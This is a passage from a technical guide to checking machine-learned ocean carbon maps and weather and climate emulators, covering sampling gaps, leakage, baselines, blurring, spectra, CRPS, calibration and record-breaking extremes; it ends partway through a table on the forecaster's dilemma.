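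The measurements themselves also contain errors. Warming a sample of seawater by ΔT degrees multiplies its pCO2 by about exp(0.0423 ΔT). An error of 0.1°C therefore shifts a reading of 400 µatm by 1.7 µatm, a fifth to a third of the average difference between sea and air. *Recalculating the Surface Ocean CO2 Atlas (SOCAT)* (2026) reports a warm bias in the temperatures that accompany the ship data. Correcting SOCAT to a satellite-based temperature record raises the estimated 2024 ocean sink by about 0.4 billion tonnes of carbon, or 12%. Training a neural network on the uncorrected data could not have revealed this bias, because the bias was in the values the network was trained to reproduce.

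To fill the empty cells, oceanographers use quantities mapped everywhere, such as sea-surface temperature, salinity, the depth of the well-mixed surface layer, chlorophyll (a sign of algae, which consume carbon) and carbon dioxide in the air. In one widely used method, SOM-FFN, a first neural network sorts the ocean into 16 provinces, each with similar conditions throughout. In each province, a second network uses the cells where ships have measured pCO2 to learn how to predict it from the mapped quantities. The researchers then apply that relationship to every cell and month.

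Sorting by conditions rather than by geography allows measurements in one ocean to inform estimates in another. It also assumes that water with similar temperature, salinity and chlorophyll has similar pCO2, whether or not a ship has measured it. If unmeasured water doesn't follow this pattern, the map will be wrong there.

Heimdal and colleagues use another method, pCO2-Residual, which first subtracts the well-understood direct effect of temperature and then trains the algorithm on what remains. This makes the result easier to interpret physically, but the method still cannot learn from unsampled winters.

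### Testing the map on a simulated ocean

Holding back some ship measurements and predicting them would test the map only along shipping routes. The Large Ensemble Testbed, which oceanographers introduced in 2021, gets round this by using simulated oceans. The test works as follows:

1. Take a climate model's simulation of the ocean from 1982 to 2016, in which pCO2 is known in every cell and month.
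2. Keep the simulated pCO2 only in the cells and months where real ships took measurements, and delete the rest.
3. Train the mapping method on what remains, using the simulation's own temperature, salinity and other mapped quantities, and reconstruct the whole ocean.
4. Calculate the carbon flow from the reconstruction and from the complete simulation, and compare them.

The testbed's builders did this with SOM-FFN for 100 simulations, 25 from each of four climate models. Each simulation had its own natural fluctuations, so an El Niño in 1997 might occur in one but not another. Using many simulations shows whether the method works in general or just happened to suit one sequence of events.

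With the long-term trend removed, the average correlation between the reconstructed and true carbon flows was 0.89 for the seasonal cycle but only 0.58 for changes from decade to decade. In the Southern Ocean, the method exaggerated the size of the decadal swings by 31%, with half of the simulations falling between 15% and 58%. The correlation with the true swings there was 0.54, so the reconstruction accounted for less than a third of their variation. A reviewer who saw only the seasonal result might reasonably have approved the reconstruction for studying decadal changes.

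The method's global average carbon flow was also misleading. It was almost exactly right only because its estimates were far too high in some regions and far too low in others, and these errors cancelled.

The 31% figure is uncertain because it is the median over four climate models with very different natural variability. The average exaggeration ranged from slightly below zero to 72% across the models, and nobody knows which of them most resembles the real Southern Ocean. The test also left out measurement errors and errors in the mapped quantities, so it measured little besides the effect of missing data.

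Better sampling removed most of the error. The researchers sampled 28 of the simulations as if floats and drifters had operated in the Southern Ocean every year since 1982. This raised coverage of the world's ocean only from 1.4% to 2.1%, but the median error in the size of the Southern Ocean's decadal swings went from a 31% overestimate to a 7% underestimate.

In *Sparse observations induce large biases in estimates of the global ocean CO2 sink* (2023), Hauck and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two mapping methods and one simulated ocean, but examined the trend, which the earlier test had removed. With present-day sampling, the methods overestimated the trend in carbon uptake by 20–35% globally and by 50–130% in the Southern Ocean. With ideal sampling, the overestimate fell below 15%. This error is more serious for policy than an exaggerated swing that eventually reverses, because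 the trend is used to judge whether the ocean is keeping up with emissions.

### Which extra measurements help

Heimdal and colleagues used the testbed to find where new measurements would help most. They dropped one of the four climate models because its Southern Ocean looked unrealistic, and worked with 75 simulations. With ship data alone, the mean pCO2 error was 0.11 µatm north of 35°N and 1.4 µatm south of 35°S. The global error was 1.3 µatm in the southern winter and 0.07 µatm in the southern summer. The same algorithm mapped both regions, so the difference between them directly measures how unequal sampling leads to unequal accuracy.

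They then added imaginary voyages by Saildrones, uncrewed solar-powered vehicles that measure pCO2 about as accurately as the best research ships. Some followed the track of a real 2019 voyage around Antarctica, and others zigzagged between 40°S and 55°S.

| Extra sampling | Extra monthly observations | Mean global pCO2 error, 1982–2016 (µatm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.63 |
| 5 vehicles near the 2019 track, winters only, 5 years | 5,022 | 0.57 |
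| 4 vehicles zigzagging, all year, 10 years | 7,600 | 0.51 |
| 13 vehicles near the 2019 track, winters only, 10 years | 25,395 | 0.39 |

The number of measurements mattered less than their timing and position. Thirteen vehicles that followed the 2019 voyage from January to early August collected 44,250 observations, but during the sampling years they did no better than a zigzag scheme with 2,500. The voyage missed part of the winter and stayed near one latitude, while the zigzags crossed the large north–south differences in pCO2. The scheme with the lowest error in the table may be impossible in practice, because some of its tracks pass through sea ice and winter darkness.

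In the years with extra sampling, the zigzag schemes cut the mean global error by up to 86%, but the typical size of the errors in individual Southern Ocean cells fell by at most 16%. The added data therefore improved the estimate of the ocean's total carbon uptake far more than the map's accuracy at any one place.

### Is the Southern Ocean sink over- or underestimated?

These experiments show that ship data are inadequate in the Southern Ocean, but they differ on the direction of the error. Hauck and colleagues found that ship sampling makes the sink look too strong, while Heimdal and colleagues found that it makes the sink look too weak. *The Southern Ocean carbon sink has been overestimated* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) corrected a reconstruction of the real ocean for the shortage of winter data, which reduced estimated average uptake between 1992 and 2021 from 1.01 to 0.87 billion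 tonnes of carbon a year. The latest test, *Improved air-sea CO2 flux estimates from sailboat measurements* (Behncke, Ilyina and colleagues, 2026), again found an underestimate.

| Study | Mapping method | Ocean used | Error in average Southern Ocean uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauck and colleagues | SOM-FFN and one other | One simulation | Too strong |
| Heimdal and colleagues | pCO2-Residual | 75 simulations from three climate models | Too weak, by 0.11–0.13 billion tonnes a year |
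| Zhong and colleagues | Ensemble of neural networks | Real measurements, with a winter correction | Too strong, by about 16% |
| Behncke and colleagues | SOM-FFN | One simulation, from a different ocean model | Too weak |

Heimdal and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the mapping method, the simulated ocean, the area covered and the calculation of the carbon flow. The later sailboat experiment helps to narrow these down. The Hauck and Behncke teams both used SOM-FFN but got opposite answers with different simulated oceans, so the mapping method cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of simulated ocean probably matters a lot. Behncke and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has too little carbon dioxide at the surface of the Southern Ocean and too strong a seasonal cycle.

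Geography may explain some of the rest. Zhong and colleagues found the largest errors south of 60°S, under winter sea ice, where the Saildrones never went. They also had no known true values to compare with, so the accuracy of their correction is limited by the few winter measurements it is based on.

Estimates that include data from real floats show a weaker sink than estimates from ship data alone, which supports Hauck and Zhong. However, the floats measure acidity, and researchers infer pCO2 from it with an uncertainty of about 11 µatm and a possible bias of up to 4 µatm. That bias would be large enough to account for much of the difference between the estimates.

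For now, a validator should not accept a correction to the average Southern Ocean sink based on one synthetic test. The evidence about trends and swings is more consistent. Hauck and colleagues and Behncke and colleagues both found exaggerated trends, although they disagreed about the average. When Heimdal and colleagues simulated Saildrone sampling over the full 35 years, an exaggerated weakening of the sink around 2000 largely disappeared.

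That weakening also appears in maps of the real ocean. In *The Spatiotemporal Distribution of Dissolved Inorganic Carbon in the Global Ocean Interior*, Ehmen, Mackay and Watson list changes in winds, ocean circulation and the growth of atmospheric carbon dioxide among the proposed causes, but warn that the variability could be an artefact of sparse data. To look for it elsewhere, they trained a neural network on measurements of carbon below the surface. Their reconstruction also has pronounced decadal variability, especially in the early 2000s, which is some evidence that part of the variability is real. But measurements from the deep ocean are sparse too, so both sets of machine-learned maps could exaggerate it.

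### When bad data improve the score

Behncke and colleagues also tested the effect of faulty new measurements. They started with 161 days of measurements that racing sailboats had already made, and these barely changed the map. Adding two imaginary voyages around Antarctica brought the average Southern Ocean carbon flow into line with the truth, but the map became worse between 2005 and 2012 and the trend stayed too steep.

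Random errors of up to 5 µatm in the sailboat data did little harm because they largely averaged out. When the researchers instead made every sailboat reading 5 or 10 µatm too high, the carbon flow estimate improved, even though the map became less accurate along the sailboats' own routes. The ship record lacked high values, and the inflated readings happened to make up for that gap elsewhere in the ocean. Readings that were too low made the estimate worse. A developer who judged a new dataset only by whether it improved the overall score would have kept the miscalibrated instruments and might have thrown out good ones.

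Statistical corrections can have a similar weakness. *Calibrating Geophysical Predictions under Constrained Probabilistic Distributions* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting a model's predictions until their overall spread matches a distribution known in advance, and tests the method on simulated carbon flows. In the real Southern Ocean, nobody has measured the winter part of that distribution, so an analyst who assumed the wrong distribution would move the predictions towards it.

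### From the maps to the Global Carbon Budget

The maps matter for policy chiefly through the Global Carbon Budget, an annual account of where emitted carbon goes. Its ocean figure combines maps based on surface measurements with physics-based ocean models. The budget then checks its accounts by calculating an imbalance:

imbalance = emissions − (growth in the atmosphere + ocean sink + land sink)

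For 2025, *Global Carbon Budget 2026* gives an imbalance of 11.7 − (4.4 + 3.2 + 3.6) = 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon. A small imbalance is encouraging, but it cannot validate the ocean maps, because an overestimated ocean sink can offset an underestimated land sink. When Friedlingstein, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026) revised the ocean sink upwards and the land sink downwards in the previous edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, the long-term imbalance stayed close to zero.

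The ocean revision had two parts, according to the research network Ocean Carbon & Biogeochemistry. One allowed for ocean models that were known to underestimate the sink. The other corrected the maps for the thin skin of water at the surface, which is cooler and saltier than the water that ships sample. Both changes are sensible, but neither makes up for the missing winter measurements.

The latest edition, published in November 2026, puts the 2025 ocean sink at 3.2 billion tonnes with an uncertainty of 0.7 billion, up from an uncertainty of 0.4 billion for 2024 in the previous edition. It also reports that estimates disagree about both the average ocean sink and its trend, whereas the previous edition mentioned disagreement only about the average. The wider range is a fairer guide for anyone using the figure. But the figure still covers the whole ocean, so a reader who needs the Southern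 Ocean's trend must go back to the individual maps and their tests.

The dispute is about the size and pace of the sink. *New Study Shows Ocean Taking Up Growing Share of Carbon Emissions* (Fimbres Wood, 2026) describes a study led by the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which found that ocean uptake has been increasing since 1990. Better measurements could narrow the uncertainty, but Behncke and colleagues report that the number of observations has fallen in recent years. An audit for JPI Oceans, a European research partnership, found that Europe has no operational centre for compiling SOCAT, so the quality and continuity of the data depend on a "global single point of failure".

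### A list of data checks

A reviewer can turn these cases into requests to the developers. Not every model needs all of them, so the reviewer should use the purpose statement to decide which ones could change the verdict.

- Plot the number of training observations by place, season and year, and mark where and when people will use the model. Ask for evidence from elsewhere wherever the two do not overlap.
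- List every change of instrument, satellite or processing method, and look for jumps in the model's output at those dates.
- Ask who made the labels, what they could see at the time and what habits or rules they followed. Have a second group relabel a sample without seeing the first labels.
- If the training target is a reanalysis, compare both the reanalysis and the learned model with observations that the reanalysis did not use. Do this for the quantity in the purpose statement, including its extremes.
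- Report errors separately for well-measured and poorly measured regions, and for each season. Do not accept a global average alone.
- For a reconstruction, delete data from a simulation to match the real gaps and see whether the method recovers the truth. Use at least two simulations from different models, and check the average, the seasonal cycle and the trend separately.
- Add a constant offset to some of the measurements as well as random noise. If the score improves, find out which other error the offset is cancelling.
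- Make sure that the test data are not near-copies of the training data, such as readings from the same voyage.
- Supply a map of which values people measured and which the model filled in, and keep it attached to the dataset when others download it.

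## Splitting the data, choosing baselines and choosing scores

A model trained on sound data can still appear better than it is. Its developers may have tested it on data too similar to the training data, compared it only with weak baselines, or chosen a score that rewards the wrong behaviour. A reviewer can find these faults without understanding how the model works internally.

### Leakage

Leakage gives a model information in training or testing that it would not have in use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship does not hold in new cases, so the model loses the skill that depended on it.

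Twenty reviews from 17 fields together reported errors in 329 papers. The reviews were chosen because they had found problems, so the total is a minimum and does not give an error rate. None of the fields was weather or climate science, but one was satellite imaging, where the review found faults in all 17 papers it examined.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars. They found errors in four, the only four that reported complex models beating logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After correction, the advantage vanished in three and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the papers could not have revealed the errors, so reviewers also need the code and data.

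One way information can leak into a weather or climate model is through data preparation. Developers usually rescale each variable by its average and spread, which they should calculate from the training years alone. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to the ACE2 emulator in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*. They kept 1996–2010 and 2020 out of training but calculated the averages and spreads from 1990–2019. The effect is almost certainly negligible, since an average contains very little information about any particular day. Filling gaps in the training and test data together is far more dangerous, and it invalidated the main finding of one of the civil-war papers.

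Testers can also leak information about the future by supplying an input that users will not have. This would happen if they gave the river authority's emulator the sea-surface temperatures observed on each of the ten forecast days. McGibbon and colleagues avoid this by holding sea-surface temperature and sea ice at their starting values throughout each weather forecast. They do supply the observed values in their long climate runs, which is legitimate because those runs test how the atmosphere responds to a given ocean.

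Starting conditions can also leak later observations into a forecast. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, notes that ERA5 draws on observations from a 12-hour window, while ECMWF's operational forecasts use a 6-hour one. A forecast that starts from ERA5 can therefore benefit from observations made up to six hours later, an advantage of roughly six hours of skill. Huawei had compared Pangu-Weather, its early learned model, with ECMWF's forecasts on these unequal terms.

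### Why random splits fail

Developers in many fields set aside a random tenth of their data for testing, which works if the examples are independent. Ocean and weather measurements are not independent, because readings taken close together in space or time tend to be alike, a property called *autocorrelation*. A random split therefore puts very similar readings in both the training data and the test data.

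Suppose a survey measures chlorophyll twice, a day apart, in each of four bays. A crude model predicts chlorophyll at any place by copying the nearest reading in its training data, or the average of the two readings if the nearest bay has both.

| Bay | Readings (mg/m³) | Nearest other bay | Error with a random split | Error with a whole bay held out | Error of averaging the other three bays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
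| A | 2.0, 2.2 | B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| B | 5.0, 5.2 | C | 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| C | 1.0, 1.2 | D | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| D | 4.0, 4.2 | C | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Average | | | 0.2 | 3.25 | 2.0 |

If the random split puts one reading from each bay in the test set, the model looks excellent. When whole bays are held out, its error is 16 times larger, and it does worse than guessing the average regardless of location. The random split would still be the right test if users only wanted to fill in missing days in these same four bays. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise don't count dependence between training and test data as leakage if the cases of interest depend on the training data in the same way.

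A similar problem occurs with real ocean data. Gray, Boss and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Machine Learning in Ocean Remote Sensing*, trained a model on the North Pacific to estimate chlorophyll from the colour of the water. It also worked in the South Pacific, but was much less accurate in the North Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico. A random split of the North Pacific data could not have revealed this. They also warn that half of the light measurements from profiling floats come from the Mediterranean, so a random test on those data would largely measure skill in one small sea. Accuracy can also drop between seasons. A model that detected oyster reefs in images very well in spring was much less accurate in autumn, when the marsh plants had died back and the light had changed.

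For a model that must work in future years, Gray and colleagues recommend splitting a 2010–2020 record by date, with 2010–2015 for training, 2016–2018 for validation and 2019–2020 for testing. Developers use the validation data to compare settings, such as the size of the network. Each comparison fits the model a little to those data, so the final score has to come from test data that were not used to choose the settings. Developers should also leave a gap between the periods, because the weather on 31 December resembles the weather on 1 January. A few weeks may be enough for the atmosphere, but the deep ocean changes so slowly that even a gap of years may be too short.

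ACE2.5-ERA5 was tested on 2001–2010 after training on years both before and after that decade. Holding out a whole decade keeps near-copies of the training data out of the test, but a good result shows only that the model can fill in a decade within the range of the record. Ullrich and colleagues point out that the observed record is just one of the courses the weather could have taken, and that developers who train on all of it have no observations left for testing.

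The choice of split can also determine which model appears best. Gray and colleagues compared a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network on the chlorophyll data. In one split, the random forest had the lowest error. When they repeated the comparison 100 times, reshuffling the split and allowing for measurement error, they could no longer tell whether the random forest or the neural network was better. Most of the uncertainty came from the split. Similarly, if the river authority's test years contain only 20 heavy-rain events, catching 17 of them is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 62% and 97%.

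### Baselines and the ClimateBench case

A model's score means little without the score of a simple method on the same task. For weather forecasts, the usual baselines are *persistence*, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, and *climatology*, which predicts the average for the date. The history of ClimateBench, a public test for climate emulators, shows what can happen without a good baseline.

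The emulators in ClimateBench predict climate directly from emissions, without simulating the weather. Each receives emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and black carbon, and must reproduce the maps of yearly climate that a physics-based model, NorESM2-LM, computed from them. Developers train the emulators on 753 simulated years from six scenarios and test them on the years 2080–2100 of a seventh, whose emissions fall within the range of the training data. Researchers had been citing neural networks as the best performers, especially ClimaX, which has 108 million parameters.

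Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, entered *linear pattern scaling*, a method that dates from 1990. It has two steps:

T(t) = w · x(t) + b

yᵢ(t) = wᵢ · T(t) + bᵢ

Here x is the total carbon dioxide emitted up to year t, T is global warming, and yᵢ is the change in temperature, rainfall or another quantity in grid cell i. If wᵢ is 1.5 for temperature, cell i warms by 1.5°C for every degree of global warming in every scenario. The method does not use the other three pollutants and has about 27,700 parameters. An earlier ClimateBench entry also used pattern scaling, but it took T from the test simulation, so its input contained part of the answer. Lütjens and colleagues estimated T from emissions instead, which made the comparison fair.

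| Quantity mapped | Pattern scaling: normalised error | ClimaX: normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Difference between day and night temperature | 8.02 | 6.69 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall (90th percentile) | 2.25 | 2.68 |

Pattern scaling beat ClimaX on three of the four maps. ClimaX did better on some other measures, including global average rainfall, and each had the better result on six of the benchmark's 12 scores.

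The temperature result was unsurprising, because local temperature changes almost linearly with global warming. Rainfall often does not, so Lütjens and colleagues suspected a problem with the benchmark. Its target maps were averages of only three simulations per scenario, each with its own natural fluctuations. Averaging n simulations reduces independent fluctuations to 1/√n of their original size, which is 58% for three simulations and 14% for 50. A flexible neural network can fit a slow natural swing in the training data as if it were an effect of emissions, whereas a straight line is too simple to fit the swing.

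To test this, they used another physics-based model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR, which had 50 simulations per scenario. They trained pattern scaling and a neural network of about 485,000 parameters on averages of different numbers of simulations, and always scored them against the average of all 50. For rainfall, pattern scaling was better with three simulations, the two were equal at about six, and the network was better with more. For temperature, pattern scaling was better for every number of simulations.

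| Trained on the average of 50 simulations | Temperature error (°C) | Rainfall error (mm per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scaling | 0.099 | 0.0785 |
| Neural network | 0.135 | 0.0748 |

The network's lead on rainfall is only about 5%, and even that may be an overestimate. Lütjens and colleagues stopped training the network when its error on the test data stopped improving, which gave it some advantage on the test. They did not run ClimaX on the new data, so this experiment does not show whether ClimaX would outperform pattern scaling there.

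Gray and colleagues argue that a simpler and more physical model is generally better when measurements do not cover all the states of the ocean. The ClimateBench result supports this where the data are few and noisy, but it also shows a more complex model catching up when the data improve. Pattern scaling cannot replace an emulator in many uses, because it has trouble with the local effects of air pollution and with scenarios in which temperature peaks and then falls, and the version tested here does not give daily weather.

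### Why average error rewards blurred maps

Even with a fair split and a good baseline, squared error favours forecasts that blur storms. Suppose, for example, rain falls in only one of four neighbouring cells, so the true values are 0, 10, 0, 0.

| Forecast | Values | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, but one cell off | 0, 0, 10, 0 | 200 |
| Blurred | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 50 |
| No rain | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |

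The sharp forecast scores worst, behind even a forecast of no rain. Yet if the authorities issue a warning at 8, only the sharp forecast would trigger one. Summing absolute errors instead gives 20, 10 and 10, so the sharp forecast still has the largest error.

The blurred map is a sensible response to uncertainty under this score. If the rain is equally likely to fall in the second or third cell, the blurred forecast has a squared error of 50 either way. A sharp guess has an error of 0 half the time and 200 the other half, for an average of 100. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards the average of the possible outcomes, which may be a kind of weather that never occurs.

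### Power spectra and effective resolution

A *power spectrum* makes the blurring measurable. It treats a map as a sum of waves, from ones that span the globe to ones a few grid cells long, and gives the amount of variation at each wavelength. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, divide the forecast's power E at each wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit around the globe) by that of a reference such as ERA5:

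R(k) = E_forecast(k) / E_reference(k)

They define *effective resolution* as the wavelength at which R falls below 50% and stays there for five wavenumbers in a row. A model can have a fine grid but a coarse effective resolution, much as a blurred photograph can have many pixels.

In *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2024, Bonavita gave an early warning of how large the gap could be. Pangu-Weather had a grid of about 28 kilometres, but its forecasts began to lose variation at wavelengths of 500–700 kilometres. Its upward and downward air motions were about 40% weaker than those in forecasts from ERA5's own physics-based model. Five and a half days ahead, it forecast a central pressure of 986 hectopascals for Typhoon Doksuri, compared with 957 in ECMWF's physics-based forecast and 944 in reality (a lower pressure means a stronger storm). Bonavita attributed at least part of Pangu-Weather's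 good average scores to this smoothness, but left open how much. *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced another early model, also reports blurring in that model's forecasts.

Kasteleyn and colleagues measured the effect in wind forecasts for 2020, at a height of roughly 5.5 kilometres.

| Model | Effective resolution at 12 hours (km) | At 5 days | At 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based forecast | 112 | 112 | 112 |
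| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |

The physics-based model and NeuralGCM both reached the finest values their grids allowed in this test, so neither blurred measurably by this definition. FuXi lost variation at some wavelengths but had too much at the shortest ones, where the excess may be noise. Reviewers should therefore check that a model matches the reference across the whole spectrum, and treat excess fine detail as a fault too.

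A spectrum also has to be reported with an error score, because the spectrum does not depend on where features are. A forecast could have a perfect spectrum with every storm in the wrong place.

### How far probabilistic training has cured the fault

Changing the loss function can restore much of the lost detail. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) describes an experiment that penalised errors in the spectrum directly and improved GraphCast's effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. More often, developers train a model to produce an ensemble. They feed random noise into the network, so that one starting state can lead to several different forecasts, and score the forecasts as a group.

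The usual score is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). It takes the average distance between the forecasts and the truth, then subtracts a credit for the differences among the forecasts. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, write it for M forecasts x and an outcome y as

CRPS = (1/M) Σₘ |xₘ − y| − (1/2M²) Σₘ Σₗ |xₘ − xₗ|

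A lower CRPS is better, and for a single forecast the CRPS is the absolute error. In the four-cell example, suppose an ensemble has two sharp forecasts, one with rain in the second cell and one with rain in the third. In each of those cells the first term is 5 and the credit is 2.5, which leaves 2.5 per cell and a total of 5. Two copies of the blurred forecast score 10. A model can therefore score well with sharp forecasts, as long as they cover the possibilities.

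The CRPS also has a weakness, because it scores each cell separately. If one forecast had rain in both cells and the other had none, the total would still be 5, although neither forecast would look like the real weather. McGibbon and colleagues trained one version of their emulator on CRPS alone and got maps with too much fine-scale noise. The error in its long-term average temperature was 0.94°C, compared with 0.20°C for the main version, whose loss function also compares the waves in the forecast with those in ERA5. Lang and colleagues tried twelve loss functions and got more realistic detail from the ones that took account of scale. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the method. They used small models on a coarse grid, but ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble now uses a loss function of this kind.

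At wavelengths of roughly 220–400 kilometres, ACE2 kept only 36% of the rainfall variation in ERA5, while ACE2.5-ERA5 keeps 86% and a version with six-hour steps keeps 94%. ACE2.5-ERA5 also produces days with more than 100 mm of rain about as often as ERA5 does. Probabilistic training doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that an ECMWF model trained this way beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times up to about two weeks.

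Developers still train models on squared error, however, and these models still blur. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) found that such models lost more detail with each forecast hour, mainly at scales below 100 kilometres. In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026), a model trained on squared error also lost fine detail. The models compared there differed much more in their spectra than in their ordinary scores, so a reviewer who saw only the scores would have missed most of the difference.

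Old scores can also make a model that reduces blurring look worse than a blurrier one. Five days ahead, a single ACE2.5-ERA5 forecast has an error of 63 metres in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern, compared with 40 metres for the blurrier ACE2. The sharper forecast is penalised in the same way as the sharp guess, which averaged 100 while the blurred one averaged 50. To compare the two models fairly, a reviewer should use the average of the ensemble or the CRPS.

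### Calibration

An ensemble is *calibrated* if the true outcome is statistically indistinguishable from another member. When 10% of the members of a large calibrated ensemble predict a flood, a flood follows about 10% of the time, which is what the reservoir operators need. McGibbon and colleagues check calibration in two ways. The *spread-to-skill ratio* divides the typical spread of the forecasts by the typical error of their average, and should be close to 1. A *rank histogram* counts how often the true value falls in each position relative to the sorted forecasts, from below the lowest to above the highest. Nine forecasts give ten positions, and each should occur about a tenth of the time. If the true value falls in the two end positions too often, the ensemble is too confident.

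ACE2.5-ERA5's ratio was within 4% of 1 in weather forecasts from day three onwards. But the model's simulations of global temperature from 1940 to 2025 failed the rank test, because ERA5's yearly average was higher than every simulated value too often. McGibbon and colleagues conclude that users cannot yet treat the spread of these simulations as the uncertainty in the climate. A reviewer therefore has to check calibration at the timescale of the intended use.

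Calibration alone is also not enough. If floods follow 2% of all forecasts, a model that gives a 2% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to lower a reservoir.

### A minimum test design

Kapoor and Narayanan ask developers to complete a *model info sheet* that argues why the test data had no contact with training, why each input is legitimate, and why the test data represent the cases the model is for. They concede that reviewers cannot verify the answers without the code and data. A reviewer who has both can ask for the following as a minimum:

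1. Fix the split before training, and match it to the use. Hold out whole years for a forecast, whole regions for a map of unmeasured waters, and whole scenarios for an emulator of future climate. Leave a gap wherever neighbouring data are alike.
2. Tune the model on validation data and use the test data once. Calculate any rescaling, gap-filling or selection of inputs from the training data alone.
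3. Run at least two baseline models, one very simple and one that users already rely on. Give every model the same information, and only what would be available in service.
4. Repeat the test with different held-out blocks and different random starting values for the network, and report the range of scores. If the targets come from simulations, add more simulations until the ranking stops changing.
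5. Report average error alongside a score tied to the decision, such as the number of correct and false warnings at the threshold in the purpose statement. Include every date in the test period, since picking only the dates on which something extreme happened would hide the false alarms.
6. Compare power spectra with the reference at the first, middle and last forecast times that users need, and investigate both missing and excess detail.
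7. For probability forecasts, report the CRPS and check calibration separately for the regions, seasons and lead times in the purpose statement.

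## Testing forecasts of record-breaking and rare events

A model can do well on several held-out years and still fail when a heatwave or storm is stronger than anything in its training data. Such events are too rare to change an average score much, so reviewers have to test the model's forecasts of them separately. Recent results seem to conflict. One large study found that physics-based forecasts were better for record-breaking weather, while another found that learned models were better for record-breaking heat.

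### Why average scores hide extremes

Learned weather models score very well on average. GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets, and GenCast, a Google DeepMind ensemble model, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, point out that such results are largely based on averages over the whole globe and every day tested.

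Extremes barely affect an average of that kind. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted 162,751 heat records over land in 2020 out of about 179 million temperatures tested, so fewer than one in a thousand was a record. Even if a model's squared errors were ten times larger on the records than elsewhere, the records would contribute less than 1% of its total squared error.

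How extreme the events are also matters. Several decades of training data contain many days in the hottest 1%, but none hotter than the record for that period. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found that learned models generally compete well with physics-based ones on events that are rare but present in the training data. Only a handful of the studies explicitly tested events more extreme than any in the training data.

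### A test built from broken records

Zhang and colleagues set a separate record for each grid cell and calendar month:

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m of 1979–2017

Here x(s, t) is the ERA5 value in cell s at time t. For example, the temperature at noon on 3 August 2020 counts as a heat record if it exceeds r for that cell and August. The team defined cold and wind records in the same way, and left out the sea and Antarctica. Besides the heat records, 2020 had 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The thresholds stayed fixed even if a later year exceeded them, because the models were not retrained and so could not learn from later records. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 had also trained on 2018 and 2019, which should, if anything, have helped it.

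Many of these records were not dangerous, since even an unusually mild January night counts as a heat record. In a stable climate, any given year would have about a 1-in-40 chance of beating the previous 39. The definition gives many values outside the local training range, but a health service would have to narrow it to the summer heat that harms people.

The team compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, a single run of its physics-based model. Over all of 2020, the learned models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors at most of them. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based forecast had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The 2018 results showed the same pattern.

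The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. They underestimated the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones, as if the old record were a soft limit. The physics-based forecast slightly underestimated heat and wind records, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The learned models therefore made their largest errors on the days that broke records by the most, when people are least likely to be prepared.

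They also tended to go wrong on the same events, so agreement between GraphCast and FuXi is less reassuring to a forecaster than agreement between two independent forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and the physics-based model against its own starting analyses. This is the usual practice, but it means that the two kinds of model were tested on slightly different events. The physics-based model still performed better when they scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather intended for operational use against the same ECMWF analyses. They did not test rainfall forecasts, because of ERA5's regional biases, and they did not compare the forecasts with weather-station measurements. One heatwave also produces records in many neighbouring grid cells, so the sample contains far fewer independent events than records.

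### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing a model only on days when something extreme happened can reward it for predicting extremes too often. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Suppose a town reaches 30°C on nine summer days out of ten and 40°C on the tenth, and nobody can tell in advance which day will be hot.

| Forecast | Error on hot days only (°C) | Root-mean-square error on all days (°C) |
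|---|---|---|
| 31°C every day | 9 | 3.0 |
| 40°C every day | 0 | 9.5 |

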